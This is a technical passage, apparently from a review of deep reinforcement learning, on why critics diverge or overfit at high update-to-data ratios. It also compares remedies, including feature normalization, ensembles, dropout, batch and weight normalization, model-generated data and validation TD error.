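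Off-policy data can contain the corrective transitions but too few of them. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) gives an example with two states whose features are 1 and 2 and a discount of 0.9. The policy being evaluated always goes right, which leads to the second state and stays there. The policy that collects the data goes left or right with equal probability, so it visits both states equally often. With a starting weight of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, a rightward move from the first state adds 1.6 to the weight and a rightward move from the second subtracts 0.8. The weight therefore grows, even though, as *TD Convergence* (2023) notes of the same kind of example, the second state's larger feature gives its updates more influence. A smaller learning rate would only slow the growth. *A Lecture Note on Offline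 RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the correct answer in such a case as a repelling equilibrium, meaning that a weight of 0 would stay at 0 but any other weight moves away from it.

Divergence of this kind needs three ingredients together, which researchers call the deadly triad. Removing any one of them from the single-weight example stops the growth:

- Bootstrapping. If the target were the actual return, 0, each update would shrink the weight by 1%.
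- Function approximation, meaning that states share weights. If a table held the two values separately, the first would rise to 1.089 times its starting value and stop, because updating it would no longer raise the second.
- Off-policy data. If the data came from the policy under evaluation, they would include enough visits to the next state.

High-ratio agents such as SAC have all three ingredients, which make divergence possible but not certain. In the example, the weight shrinks if the next state's feature is below about 1.01, because the discount then outweighs the difference between the two states' features.

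*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that falls just short of this threshold, in Atari agents whose networks give each action its own output. When an action earns a reward, the update raises its value in the next state too, because consecutive screens look alike. The maximum in the target then tends to select the same action again, which raises its value further. If the two states have the same feature, the estimate levels off at r/(1 − γ), or 100 for a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, so the value is severely overestimated but does not diverge.

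Chen and colleagues tested the loop by preventing the target from using the action that had just earned a reward. The score improved clearly on *Alien*, where rewards are frequent. On three other games the difference was small, and the unrestricted agent sometimes scored slightly higher. They then raised the ratio from 1 to 8 on the same four games. Scores on *Alien* and *Amidar* were higher at 4 than at lower ratios, scores on *BankHeist* kept improving up to 8, and scores on *Breakout* were best at a low ratio. Their agent also used an ensemble of networks and reset layers whose weights became lopsided, so these results show where the whole method stops gaining from reuse, which may not be where the loop becomes harmful.

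### Training hard on a thousand transitions

The most direct evidence that this happens to real critics at high ratios comes from *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024). The paper investigates the cause of the primacy bias, which other researchers had proposed in 2022 as a tendency of agents to overfit their first experiences and then learn poorly from later ones. The original evidence included a priming experiment, in which the agent collects a little random data, trains on it for a very large number of updates, and then resumes normal training. The results suggested that a primed agent lost its ability to learn altogether.

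Hussing and colleagues repeated the experiment with SAC on Finger-spin, a simple simulated task in which a finger spins an object. The agent collected 1,000 transitions and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them before returning to normal training. They ran five random seeds for each setting.

Agents that received more priming started learning later and reached lower returns, though many did eventually learn. During priming, their Q-values began at a sensible level and then grew far too large. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no true discounted return can exceed 100, yet the plots of average Q-values use a scale that runs to ten million. These estimates were for states and actions in the buffer, not for unfamiliar ones.

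The optimizer's internal state exploded as well. SAC trains its networks with Adam, which keeps running averages of the gradients (the first moment) and of their squares (the second moment). Adam divides the first by the square root of the second to set each step. The plots of these averages run to 10¹³ and 10²⁸. New data could not have caused the explosion, because the buffer did not change during priming.

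One proposed explanation is that the critic first overestimates actions missing from the replay buffer, which produces large gradients, and Adam then keeps pushing the estimates in the same direction. These two steps have been tested separately.

In the first test, a penalty during priming kept the actor close to the actions in the buffer. The Q-values diverged much less, though they did not stay entirely normal, so unseen actions account for a large share of the divergence. The penalty is not a practical remedy, because an agent that always stays close to old actions explores poorly, and nobody knows in advance when divergence will begin.

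For the second, they replaced Adam during priming with two simpler optimizers. Plain gradient descent with momentum, which has no second moment, almost eliminated the divergence. RMSProp, which keeps the second moment and drops the first, diverged even more than Adam. This suggests that the second moment is the cause. One plausible reason is that dividing by it makes the step size nearly independent of the gradient's size, so a small but persistent error moves the weights about as fast as a large one. However, the test used a smooth activation function called ELU. With the more common ReLU, the actor diverged under plain gradient descent, which can also be too slow for ordinary training.

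Common forms of regularization, such as dropout and weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, only partly reduced the divergence. Dropout recovered a good part of the final return with ReLU networks but did significantly worse with ELU. Value estimates still exploded even though the agents used the smaller of two critics' estimates. Hussing and colleagues regard this as their main evidence that the cause lies in how the network trains and not only in the statistical bias of taking a maximum.

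In some runs, the agent had to unlearn its inflated values after priming before it could make progress. In others, the values fell from very high to very low, and the critic's features collapsed into fewer independent directions. Some of these critics recovered when new data arrived, but others did not, which may explain the total failures in the 2022 experiment.

Priming is an artificial worst case, but ordinary training at a high ratio shows similar behaviour. In five SAC runs at a ratio of 32, training a simulated humanoid to run, Q-values exploded at unpredictable times, not only at the start. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) suggests that the same may happen in MBPO at a ratio of 20, based on the finding that its policy never improved on a random one. This evidence is weaker, since a policy can fail to improve for many reasons.

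### Keeping the critic's features at length 1

If large values start in the early layers of the critic, then a fix can target those layers. The critic consists of an encoder, which turns a state and action into a list of features φ(s, a), and a final layer of weights w that combines them into a Q-value. Hussing and colleagues divide the feature vector by its own length before the final layer:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) / ‖φ(s, a)‖

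Output feature normalization (OFN) rescales the encoder's output feature vector to length 1, which takes one line of code. The Q-value can then never exceed the length of the last layer's weight vector, w. The encoder can still change the direction of the features, but only the last layer can change the scale of the values.

In the example with one weight, dividing each feature by its length turns both 1 and 1.1 into 1. The next state's target is then 0.99w, and each update shrinks the weight by 0.01% instead of increasing it. With many features, repeating a single transition also always shrinks its TD error if the features stay fixed, because the update moves the estimate for the current state further than it moves the target. But this doesn't guarantee stability in general, since training on a mixture of transitions can still diverge with features of length 1, and the features in a real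 network change during training. The normalization can also produce large gradients when the original vector is very short.

In the priming experiment, OFN eliminated the divergence. After 100,000 priming updates, the agent began learning immediately and reached nearly the same return as an unprimed agent. Its average Q-values were roughly a tenth of the return, which is about right because, with γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of a steady reward over 1,000 steps is about a tenth of the undiscounted sum.

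Hussing and colleagues then trained agents on 15 DeepMind Control tasks for 500,000 steps, with ten seeds per task, at ratios of 8 and 32. They compared OFN with plain SAC and SAC with resets, which periodically reinitializes the networks and relearns from the buffer. They used existing hyperparameters without tuning them for OFN.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| OFN against plain SAC, ratios 8 and 32 | OFN clearly better at both |
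| OFN at 8 against SAC with resets at 32 | Similar average scores, with a quarter of the updates per step |
| OFN at 32 against OFN at 8 | Slightly worse at 32 |
| OFN at 32 with actor resets only | Recovers much of that loss |
| OFN at 32 with full resets | Best mean score of all |

The simulated dog tasks are a harder test, because the dog has a complex body and SAC usually earns almost no reward on them. SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, since restarting gains nothing when the buffer holds no useful experience. With OFN, the agent did very well on all the dog tasks at a ratio of only 1. Adding resets and raising the ratio to 8 let it match TD-MPC2, a strong method that learns a model of the environment, though the TD-MPC2 results came from only three seeds. The success at a ratio of 1 means that divergence can stop an agent from learning even without extra updates. Hussing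 and colleagues noticed that Q-values diverged most readily in tasks whose early rewards were small and uninformative.

### Divergence or overfitting

Hussing and colleagues argue that divergence explains more of the failure at high ratios than overfitting to early data does. An overfitted critic should fit its training transitions well and fail on new ones, but the diverged critics failed on their training transitions. In the humanoid runs, the loss on the agent's own data rose by many orders of magnitude along with the Q-values. Primed agents could also recover with enough new data, and OFN, which changes how the critic scales its features, let them learn without discarding what they had already learned. OFN should not have been enough if early data had permanently damaged the agent.

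The argument is strong for runs in which Q-values explode, but it applies less to runs in which they stay in a normal range, and those could still overfit. The experiments track the loss on training data and do not compare it with the loss on held-out transitions, so they cannot measure how much overfitting remains once the values are stable. OFN's gains also don't isolate the harm from divergence, because normalization can make a network easier to train in other ways.

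Resets still helped agents that used OFN, which is the clearest sign that divergence is not the only cause. At a ratio of 32, resetting the actor alone helped, and resetting the critic too helped further. Part of the trouble therefore lies in the actor, which OFN does not change. Value estimates that are too low may also contribute. On Hopper-hop, a one-legged hopping task where SAC with resets had beaten OFN, an OFN agent with a single critic did better than either. Without the minimum over two critics, its value estimates for new actions were less pessimistic. Using a single critic made learning unstable on some other tasks, so it is not a general solution.

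The settings may also have made divergence more likely than usual. The paper lists a learning rate of 0.004 for the critic, about 13 times the rate in the original SAC experiments. If that is not a misprint, it would make the value estimates grow considerably faster. Preliminary experiments also showed a link between divergence and how fast the target network updates, which the paper leaves for later work.

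*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of growing values from those of losing useful features, another suspected cause of training failure. The experiments used SAC with very wide critics and no normalization. At a ratio of 16 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, most of the critic's units went dormant, yet the agents kept learning and their values never exploded. At a ratio of 4 on two other tasks, early Q-value growth, but not the number of dormant units, predicted which runs would explode soonest. This supports the view that runaway values are the more dangerous failure. However, with layer normalization on Walker2d at a ratio of 4, the explosions stopped but the return also fell.

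## Keeping value estimates stable with ensembles, normalization and model-generated data

Rescaling the critic's features stopped Q-values from exploding in Hussing and colleagues' experiments, but a critic whose values stay in a sensible range can still be wrong about which action is best. To make high update-to-data ratios work, researchers have also averaged errors over many critics, limited what a single critic can output, and supplied data on actions missing from the replay buffer. These remedies vary widely in how much computation they need, and most fail on some tasks.

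### Ten critics and a random pair

REDQ, the ensemble method that Chen and colleagues published in 2021, does the following after each environment step.

1. The agent draws a batch of 256 transitions from the buffer.
2. It picks two of its ten critics at random.
3. For each transition, the actor proposes a next action a′. The agent takes the smaller of the two chosen critics' target-network estimates for a′ and computes the target from it as SAC does.
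4. All ten critics take a gradient step towards that one target.
5. Each of the ten target networks moves slightly towards its critic.
6. After 20 rounds of steps 1 to 5, the actor takes one step towards actions that score highly on the average of all ten critics.

Two settings control the errors, the number of critics N (here ten) and the number M that enter the minimum (here two). Chen and colleagues prove that, in a tabular version of REDQ, the target's expected error depends on M and not on N, assuming that the critics' errors are independent and average zero. On average, the target is never too low when M = 1, never rises as M increases, and is too low when M is large enough.

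The table gives the average error of the largest estimated value after taking the minimum over M critics, using the earlier Gaussian example of overestimation in which every action is worth 0.

| Critics in the minimum, M | Two actions | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.56 | +1.54 |
| 2 | −0.10 | +0.67 |
| 3 | −0.43 | +0.26 |
| 4 | −0.64 | 0.00 |

The best M depends on the number of competing actions, so no single M is right for every task. Underestimation also accumulates through bootstrapping, so with γ = 0.99, a constant error of −0.43 per target grows to about −43.

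Chen and colleagues tried several values of M, including fractional ones such as 1.5, for which they used one critic in half of the updates and two in the other half. On Ant, M = 2 gave the best results, and larger values made the estimates so pessimistic that learning suffered. Maxmin Q-learning, an earlier method that takes the minimum over the whole ensemble, became unstable for this reason with more than three critics. REDQ avoids the problem because its ensemble can grow while M stays at 2.

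A larger N is meant to reduce noise. If ten critics make independent errors, the error of their average has a tenth of the variance of a single critic's error, and the actor learns from that average. To test this in practice, Chen and colleagues ran the current policy, recorded the discounted return from each state-action pair it visited, and compared it with the critics' estimate. They measured both the mean of the error and its standard deviation across state-action pairs. The standard deviation matters because an uneven error can change how the critic ranks actions, while a uniform error does little harm, since a critic that overvalues every action by 10 still ranks them correctly.

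At an update-to-data ratio of 20 on Ant, REDQ kept the spread of its value errors close to zero for most of training and underestimated values by a small, steady amount. SAC at the same ratio had a large spread, and its average error fluctuated. An ensemble of ten critics that averaged its targets without taking a minimum did better than SAC but worse than REDQ. Using five critics already helped a great deal.

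Unlike REDQ, MBPO learns a simulator of the environment. At the same update-to-data ratio of 20, REDQ scored 1.4 times as high as MBPO halfway through training and 1.1 times as high at the end, averaged over four tasks. MBPO also took about 75% longer to run.

The weak point in the theory is its assumption that the critics' errors are independent. All ten critics train on the same buffer towards the same target, so they are likely to share some errors, and averaging cannot remove an error that every critic makes. Shared errors are most likely for actions that do not appear in the buffer.

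### Dropout in place of most of the critics

REDQ spends most of its time updating its ten critics. In *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hiraoka and colleagues (2021) replaced them with two critics that use dropout and layer normalization. Dropout makes a critic's estimate for the same action vary slightly between forward passes. Hiraoka and colleagues treat each pass as a draw from a collection of plausible critics, similar to REDQ's random choice of two critics. Their algorithm, DroQ, uses the minimum of its two critics' estimates for the target and otherwise follows REDQ, including the update-to-data ratio of 20.

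The table gives their measurements on Ant. The time covers one environment step with its 20 rounds of updates, on an old GPU.

| Method, at a ratio of 20 | Time per environment step | Parameters in the networks | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.89 s | 152,578 | 73 MB |
| DroQ | 0.95 s | 152,578 | 73 MB |
| REDQ | 2.34 s | 752,650 | 241 MB |

DroQ and REDQ learned at almost the same rate on Ant and Walker2d, while REDQ was slightly better on Humanoid and DroQ was better on Hopper. With its ensemble reduced to three critics, REDQ ran about as fast as DroQ but did worse on every task except Hopper. REDQ with five critics was slower than DroQ and still somewhat worse.

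On Ant and Humanoid, removing either dropout or layer normalization from DroQ lowered the return and increased the estimation error significantly. Using one dropout critic and evaluating it twice, instead of training two, also lowered the return. Dropout in the target mattered most on Ant, while dropout in the estimate being trained mattered most on Humanoid.

Layer normalization alone may be enough on easier tasks, since SAC with layer normalization beat REDQ on Smith and colleagues' simulated walking robot. It is worth trying first because it takes only one extra line of code per layer.

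### The bound that layer normalization sets

Layer normalization limits how large a Q-value can be, for any state and any action. Suppose the critic's last hidden layer computes n numbers, h₁ to hₙ, for a given state and action. Layer normalization subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation s:

zᵢ = (hᵢ − μ) / s

By the definition of the standard deviation, the squares of the z values add up to n, so the vector z always has length √n. The next operation, the ReLU activation, replaces negative values with zero, which can only make the vector shorter. The Q-value is the product of this vector with the output weights w, and a product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. So

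|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖ × √n

plus the size of the output layer's constant term, if it has one. The state and action have dropped out of the right-hand side. The bound therefore holds equally for actions in the buffer and for actions that nobody has tried. Many implementations also multiply each zᵢ by a learned scale and add a learned offset, which changes the constant but not the argument.

If a network has 256 units in its last hidden layer (√n = 16) and output weights of length 5, its Q-values cannot exceed 80. For comparison, true values on Finger-spin cannot exceed 100.

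A layer with three hidden units shows how normalization limits the estimate at an unseen action. Suppose the units have values 1, 2 and 3 for an action in the buffer, and moving the action in some direction raises only the first. Without normalization, a critic that outputs the value of the first unit gives 1 at the start, 11 after the unit rises by 10, and 1,001 after it rises by 1,000. With normalization, it gives −1.22, 1.41 and 1.41. The estimate levels off because raising one unit also raises the standard deviation that divides it. SAC limits actions to a fixed range, so an action cannot move arbitrarily far, but growing weights in the early layers have the same effect as growing actions. Normalization cancels that growth too, since multiplying every hᵢ by 100 leaves every zᵢ unchanged.

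The bound does not guarantee that estimates within the permitted range are accurate. It also depends on the length of w, which training can increase, so weight decay on the output layer is a natural addition. Layer normalization followed by ReLU gives less protection than Hussing and colleagues' normalization, because the feature vector's length after ReLU can lie anywhere between 1 and √(n − 1). The next state's features can therefore still be larger than the current state's, which made the single-weight example diverge.

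### Batch normalization without target networks

Layer normalization uses the mean and standard deviation across a layer's units for one input, while batch normalization uses those of each unit across a batch of inputs. Batch normalization speeds up training in much of supervised learning but worked badly in off-policy agents. Hiraoka and colleagues, for example, found that it did not help at high update-to-data ratios.

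*CrossNorm* (Bhatt, Argus and colleagues, 2019) explains why batch normalization can destabilize the critic. Each update evaluates the critic on stored states and actions to get the current estimate, and on next states with the current actor's actions to get the target. The two sets of actions come from different policies and have different averages inside the network. If each pass uses its own averages, the estimate and the target are on different scales. If the target pass uses running averages from the stored actions, the current actor's actions are normalized incorrectly.

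The solution was to join the two batches and run them through the critic in a single pass, using the same averages for both. With this change, DDPG, a single-critic predecessor of SAC, trained stably on four simulated tasks without a target network. Ordinary DDPG failed to learn any of them without one.

The single-weight example, with features of 1 and 1.1, shows how subtracting a shared average can stop divergence. The shared mean is 1.05, so the features become −0.05 and 0.05. The estimate is −0.05w, the target is 0.99 × 0.05w = 0.0495w, and the error is 0.0995w. Because the current state's feature is negative, reducing the error shrinks the weight towards its correct value of 0. Subtracting the stored actions' average, 1, in both passes would give features of 0 and 0.1, and the weight would never change. Bhatt and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger problems. Subtracting a mean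 that included some of the target's features led to convergence, while using only the stored actions' features put the agent close to the unstable region.

*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) applied the joint pass to SAC and removed the target networks. At a ratio of 1, it learned with fewer environment steps than REDQ and DroQ did at a ratio of 20, but it used much wider critics. According to the documentation of the SB3-Contrib implementation, the original critic has hidden layers of 2,048 units. SAC usually has 256, so CrossQ has 64 times as many weights between two hidden layers. CrossQ can still be much faster, because a GPU runs the computation within one wide-critic update in parallel, while 20 updates must run one after another.

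#### Weight growth at higher ratios

CrossQ learned a lot from one update per step. In *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025) tested whether more updates would help further. They tuned CrossQ's learning rates and network sizes at ratios of 1 and 5 and found mixed results. The agent did worse at 5 on a task where a simulated dog must stand, and about the same at both ratios on one where the dog must trot. On a walking humanoid, it did better at 5 than at 1 but only matched plain SAC.

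They first checked the spread of the Q-value errors, which had explained the difference between REDQ and SAC. It did not explain the failures here, since the dog that failed to stand reliably at a ratio of 5 had a small spread. The critic's weights did change with the ratio, growing faster and ending up larger at 5.

Large weights slow down learning in a network with batch normalization. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant c leaves the output unchanged, because normalization divides the constant out, but it makes the gradient c times smaller. A plain gradient step is then c times smaller relative to weights that are c times larger, so it changes their direction c² times less. If the weights are three times as large, the network learns nine times more slowly with plain gradient descent. With Adam, the slowdown is closer to three times, because Adam's step size hardly depends on the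 gradient's size. Researchers call this a falling effective learning rate. A higher update-to-data ratio means more weight updates per environment step, so the slowdown begins after fewer environment steps.

Palenicek and colleagues' remedy is weight normalization, which rescales the weights of the first two layers to length 1 after every gradient step. Because of batch normalization, this rescaling doesn't change the critic's output. They applied weight decay to the output layer instead, since no normalization follows it. They also brought back target networks and ran the joint pass through both the critic and its target copy.

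They tested the agent on 25 tasks, 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite and ten from MyoSuite, which simulates muscles and tendons. Each run lasted a million steps, with ten seeds per task. On the DeepMind Control tasks, performance now improved as the update-to-data ratio rose from 1 to 2 to 5. At a ratio of 5, the agent was competitive with BRO at 10, with about 600,000 parameters instead of 5 million and no resets. Removing weight normalization hurt performance more than any other change they tried, and the agent then learned nothing useful on many MyoSuite tasks. Removing the target networks hurt performance almost as much on DeepMind Control but not at all on MyoSuite, so CrossQ's claim that they are unnecessary holds only for some tasks.

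The experiments stopped at an update-to-data ratio of 5 because of the computing budget, so the method's behaviour at 20 is unknown. The ratios for CrossQ and BRO also may not be directly comparable, because the listed settings repeat each CrossQ action for two simulator steps and each BRO action for one.

### Larger critics with normalization in every layer

*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) introduced BRO, the large-network agent in Rybkin and colleagues' experiments. Its critic has layer normalization after every dense layer and shortcut connections around pairs of layers, which make deeper networks easier to train. BRO also uses weight decay and periodic resets. A second actor explores actions with uncertain but possibly high values, and the critic predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average.

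The architecture's stability is clearest on the dog tasks. Nauman and colleagues ran the BRO algorithm with each of three critic networks: their own, a plain network, and one with spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input.

| Critic network | Final return | Average Q-value | TD loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's own | 764 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalization | 74 | 154 | 43,100 |
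| Plain | 167 | 120,000 | 60 million |

The plain network's values exploded, as Hussing and colleagues had seen, but keeping values moderate was not sufficient on these tasks. The spectrally normalized critic's average Q-value was only about two and a half times that of BRO's own network, yet the critic learned almost nothing because it could not fit its targets.

BRO averages its two critics instead of taking their minimum. In most earlier agents that would risk overestimation, but Nauman and colleagues found that the regularized network did not overestimate and performed significantly better without the pessimism of the minimum. The same network gave weak results in ordinary SAC without BRO's other changes.

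The BRO paper compared the effects of critic size and update-to-data ratio, using five critics from 0.55 to 26 million parameters and five ratios from 1 to 15. Increasing either helped, but size helped more, with most of the gain reached at about 5 million parameters. A critic with 26 million parameters at a ratio of 1 did significantly better than a small one at 15 and took a third of the time. Enlarging a small critic is therefore probably a better first step than raising the ratio to 15, provided the hardware can update the larger critic in parallel. A physical robot with a small onboard computer may not be able to do this, and the paper lists memory and speed during fast control among its limitations.

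SimBa standardizes the agent's observations with running averages, passes them through blocks with shortcut connections, and applies layer normalization at the end. Its successor, SimbaV2, replaces layer normalization with rescaling both features and weights to length 1, which combines Hussing and colleagues' treatment of features with something close to weight normalization. Song and colleagues (2026) treated SimbaV2 as the strongest existing agent for continuous control and built on it in their tests at update-to-data ratios of 1, 10 and 20.

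### Generated data for actions the buffer lacks

These methods change the critic or combine several critics, but none adds information about actions that the buffer does not contain. Suppose an old policy moved from state A to state B and then turned left, while the current policy would turn right at B. The target for A then depends on the value of turning right at B. The buffer may have no example of that action at B, even if it contains plenty of data about both policies.

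*MAD-TD* gives a mathematical version for critics with fixed features, where stability depends on a matrix that splits into two parts:

Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠᵢ) + γ Σ DᵢP(Πᵢ − Π)

Here Dᵢ is how often old policy i visited each state and action, P contains the environment's transition probabilities, Πᵢ is old policy i, and Π is the current policy. The first sum describes each policy learning about its own behaviour and does not destabilize training. The second sum measures the difference between the old policies and the current one, and training is guaranteed to be stable only if this sum is zero. The formula is only a guide for deep networks, because their features change during training.

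The paper's experiment measured these errors on a dog-walking task. The agent used TD3, which is similar to SAC but has no bonus for randomness, with a regularized network and two critics. While it trained at a ratio of 1, the researchers held back 5% of its transitions. At regular intervals they computed the critic's error on the training data and on the held-back data. They also set the simulator to each held-back state, took the action that the current policy would choose, and computed the error on the resulting transition. The error was higher on the held-back data than on the training data, which indicates ordinary overfitting, and higher still on the current policy's actions. Overestimation also increased as the ratio went from 1 to 8 to 16.

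MAD-TD therefore learns a model of the environment that predicts the reward and the features of the next state. It replaces 5% of the transitions in each batch with generated ones, whereas MBPO trains mostly on generated data. For each generated transition, the model starts from a real stored state and predicts one step ahead under the current policy's action. The small share keeps the model's errors from dominating, and predicting only one step keeps them from compounding.

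The model is probably more reliable than the critic on these actions, because training pushes the actor toward actions the critic overestimates but does not push it toward the model's errors in the same way.

On the dog tasks, without resets, the agent trained without generated data stagnated or got worse as the update ratio rose. With 5% generated data, returns improved or stayed level at every ratio up to 16, but the gain from raising the ratio was small except on the run task, the hardest of the four. This suggests that part of the reported benefit of extra updates may have come from overcoming errors that a better critic would not make.

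Two further tests support the explanation. When the model generated transitions for random actions instead of actions from the current policy, performance fell almost to that of the agent without generated data, so extra data alone did not explain the improvement. Performance also fell steadily as the model shrank, although a model with only 64 hidden units still helped a little.

At its default ratio of 8, MAD-TD matched or outperformed BRO and TD-MPC2 on the hard dog and humanoid tasks, depending on how many simulator steps each action lasted. Resets barely changed its results, whereas BRO was unreliable without them. MAD-TD needs an accurate model of the task, which may be hard to learn for a robot that handles many objects. Training was much more stable when the researchers updated the model and feature encoder once per environment step and raised the ratio only for the critic and actor.

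### Features that degrade at high ratios

That restraint avoids the problem that Song and colleagues address with R2R2. They study agents that use self-predictive learning, in which an encoder turns each state into a list of features and a predictor learns to forecast the next state's features from the current features and the action. This lets the agent learn from every transition, even when rewards are rare. At a ratio of 20, the encoder and predictor also train 20 times per environment step. Song and colleagues argue that both overfit the limited data as a result, and that remedies aimed at the critic's output do not prevent it.

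R2R2 adds two penalties to the encoder's loss that push it to keep using all its features. The first grows when different features carry the same information, measured by the products of pairs of features averaged over a batch. The second grows when a feature hardly varies across the batch.

Similar penalties in computer vision first subtract each feature's average. Song and colleagues keep the average because self-predictive learning tends to find the leading eigenvectors of the transition probability matrix. Each row of that matrix sums to 1, so one of these eigenvectors is constant across states, and subtracting the average would remove it. They concede that the network's bias terms could in principle restore it, so their argument is about ease of training.

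Song and colleagues tested R2R2 on 11 tasks, four from OpenAI Gym and seven of the hardest from DeepMind Control. At a ratio of 20, R2R2 improved the overall score of TD7, an agent that already uses self-predictive learning, by about 22%. On the seven hard tasks, TD7's score rose from 1.02 to 1.32. Adding self-predictive learning to SimbaV2 also improved its score, and adding R2R2 brought a smaller further gain, to 1.38. Because SimbaV2's critic was already well normalized, this gain suggests that degraded features are a separate problem from inflated values. R2R2 applies only to agents that train an encoder with self-predictive learning.

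### Which remedies held across tasks

Most of these methods come from papers that compare a new agent with older ones on a few tasks. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, carried out a broader comparison. They started from SAC and sorted nine techniques into three groups:

- Critic regularization, which lowers the targets. It includes the minimum over two critics and two methods that adjust the amount of pessimism during training.
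- Network regularization, meaning layer normalization, spectral normalization or weight decay.
- Plasticity regularization, which aims to keep the network able to learn. It includes resets, a different activation function and a different optimizer.

An agent could use at most one technique from each group, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 agents. Each ran on 14 tasks at update-to-data ratios of 2 and 16, with ten seeds. Seven tasks came from DeepMind Control, mostly walking and running, and seven came from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm handles objects. The measure of a technique's reliability was its average result over all the combinations that included it.

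Methods that lower the targets did little and often hurt agents that already had another form of regularization. Taking the minimum of two critics, as SAC does by default, helped with walking and running but significantly reduced performance on MetaWorld. Layer normalization and spectral normalization reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose.

Resets were the most reliable technique at an update-to-data ratio of 16. Layer normalization was essential on the dog tasks and good on the other DeepMind Control tasks, but did very poorly on MetaWorld. Spectral normalization was moderately good on DeepMind Control and among the best on MetaWorld, though mainly at the higher ratio. Weight decay did little alone but worked well with resets. The best combination on DeepMind Control at a ratio of 16 was layer normalization with resets.

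The comparison also recorded overestimation, overfitting and several signs of plasticity loss. Overestimation had the strongest association with low returns on both collections, except on the dog tasks, where large critic gradients predicted failure better. These correlations pool runs at both ratios and many combinations of techniques, so they cannot establish what caused a failure. Resets changed the measures of overestimation and overfitting as well as plasticity, often more than the techniques aimed at those problems did, so it is hard to say which problem a reset solves.

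The design excluded pairs from the same group, so no agent had both layer normalization and weight decay. A few months later, BRO combined the two, enlarged the critic, and scored over 90% on MetaWorld with layer normalization in every layer. Layer normalization's earlier poor result there therefore seems to depend on the rest of the agent. BRO may have done better partly because it stopped taking the minimum over two critics, which had hurt performance on MetaWorld.

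Later work has also weakened the case that resets are necessary, because MAD-TD and CrossQ with weight normalization reached strong results on the dog and humanoid tasks without them. No later work has overturned the finding that a technique can work best on walking tasks and fail on a robot arm, and the main results for most of the newer agents are on walking tasks.

### Costs and risks side by side

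The ratios in the table are the highest in the experiments described here, not limits beyond which a method is known to fail.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Highest ratio tested | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDQ | Ten critics, about 2.6 times SAC's time at the same ratio | 20 | Targets too low if M is too large; errors shared by all ten critics remain |
| DroQ | 4–11% more time than SAC at the same ratio | 20 | Fails on harder tasks if either dropout or layer normalization is missing |
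| Layer normalization alone | Very small | 20 | Output weights can still grow; weak on some robot-arm tasks |
| CrossQ | Much wider critics | 5 | Weights grow and learning becomes unreliable above a ratio of 1 |
| CrossQ with weight normalization | Rescaling after each step, and target networks again | 5 | Behaviour at higher ratios unknown |
| BRO | A critic of about 5 million parameters | 15 | Depends on resets; needs hardware that can update a large network |
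| SimbaV2 | A larger network with more normalization | 20 | Features can still overfit if it trains an encoder |
| MAD-TD | Learning a model of the environment | 16 | Little benefit if the model is inaccurate |
| R2R2 | Two more loss terms and their weights to tune | 20 | Useful only with self-predictive learning |

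## Setting batch size, learning rate and network size to limit overfitting

Normalization can stop a critic's values from exploding, but the critic may still fit the transitions in its buffer much better than new ones. Batch size, learning rate and network size all affect this gap, and their best values can depend on the update-to-data ratio σ, so settings tuned at σ = 1 may work poorly at σ = 8.

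In supervised learning, the labels are fixed, and overfitting is the gap between the error on the training data and the error on held-out data. This definition fits TD learning poorly for two reasons. First, the labels are TD targets, so every change to the target network relabels the whole replay buffer, including any held-out transitions. Second, the transitions that matter most are the ones the next policy will visit, which the agent has not collected yet.

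A low TD error does not guarantee accurate values even on the training data. On the ten-state chain, a table of zeros is wrong by 1 in every state, yet nine of the ten transitions have a TD error of 0 because each estimate matches the equally wrong estimate after it. The last transition has a TD error of 1. Each sweep corrects one state and moves this error back one transition, so the mean squared TD error stays at 0.1 for nine sweeps and drops to 0 after the tenth.

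### Validation TD error as a diagnostic

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, tested the suspected causes of failure at high ratios one at a time. They worked mainly on fish-swim, the DeepMind Control task where extra updates did the most harm, with ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20. All their SAC agents divided the critic's features by their length, as Hussing and colleagues later did. Performance still fell as the ratio rose, so this protection against divergence does not remove all the harm.

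Li and colleagues first tested whether poor exploration explained why higher ratios gave worse policies. They recorded the data from one run of a strong agent and fed it, in the original order, to new agents that never chose which actions to try. Higher ratios still gave worse policies, even when the recording was shuffled so that early and late data looked alike. Neither poor exploration nor a changing data distribution could therefore be the whole cause. Overestimating the values of unseen actions explained some failures on other tasks, but on fish-swim the gap between the critic's values for the actor's actions and for the buffer's actions barely changed while the return fell.

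Validation TD error, the TD error on transitions kept out of training, did track the failure on fish-swim. To compare it with other measures, Li and colleagues used each one to choose among the four ratios, then ranked the chosen agent by its actual return. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), so a random choice would average 2.5.

| Measure used to choose | Average rank on fish-swim | Average rank on seven tasks |
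|---|---|---|
| Validation TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Gap between values of the actor's and the buffer's actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |
| Error against measured returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |

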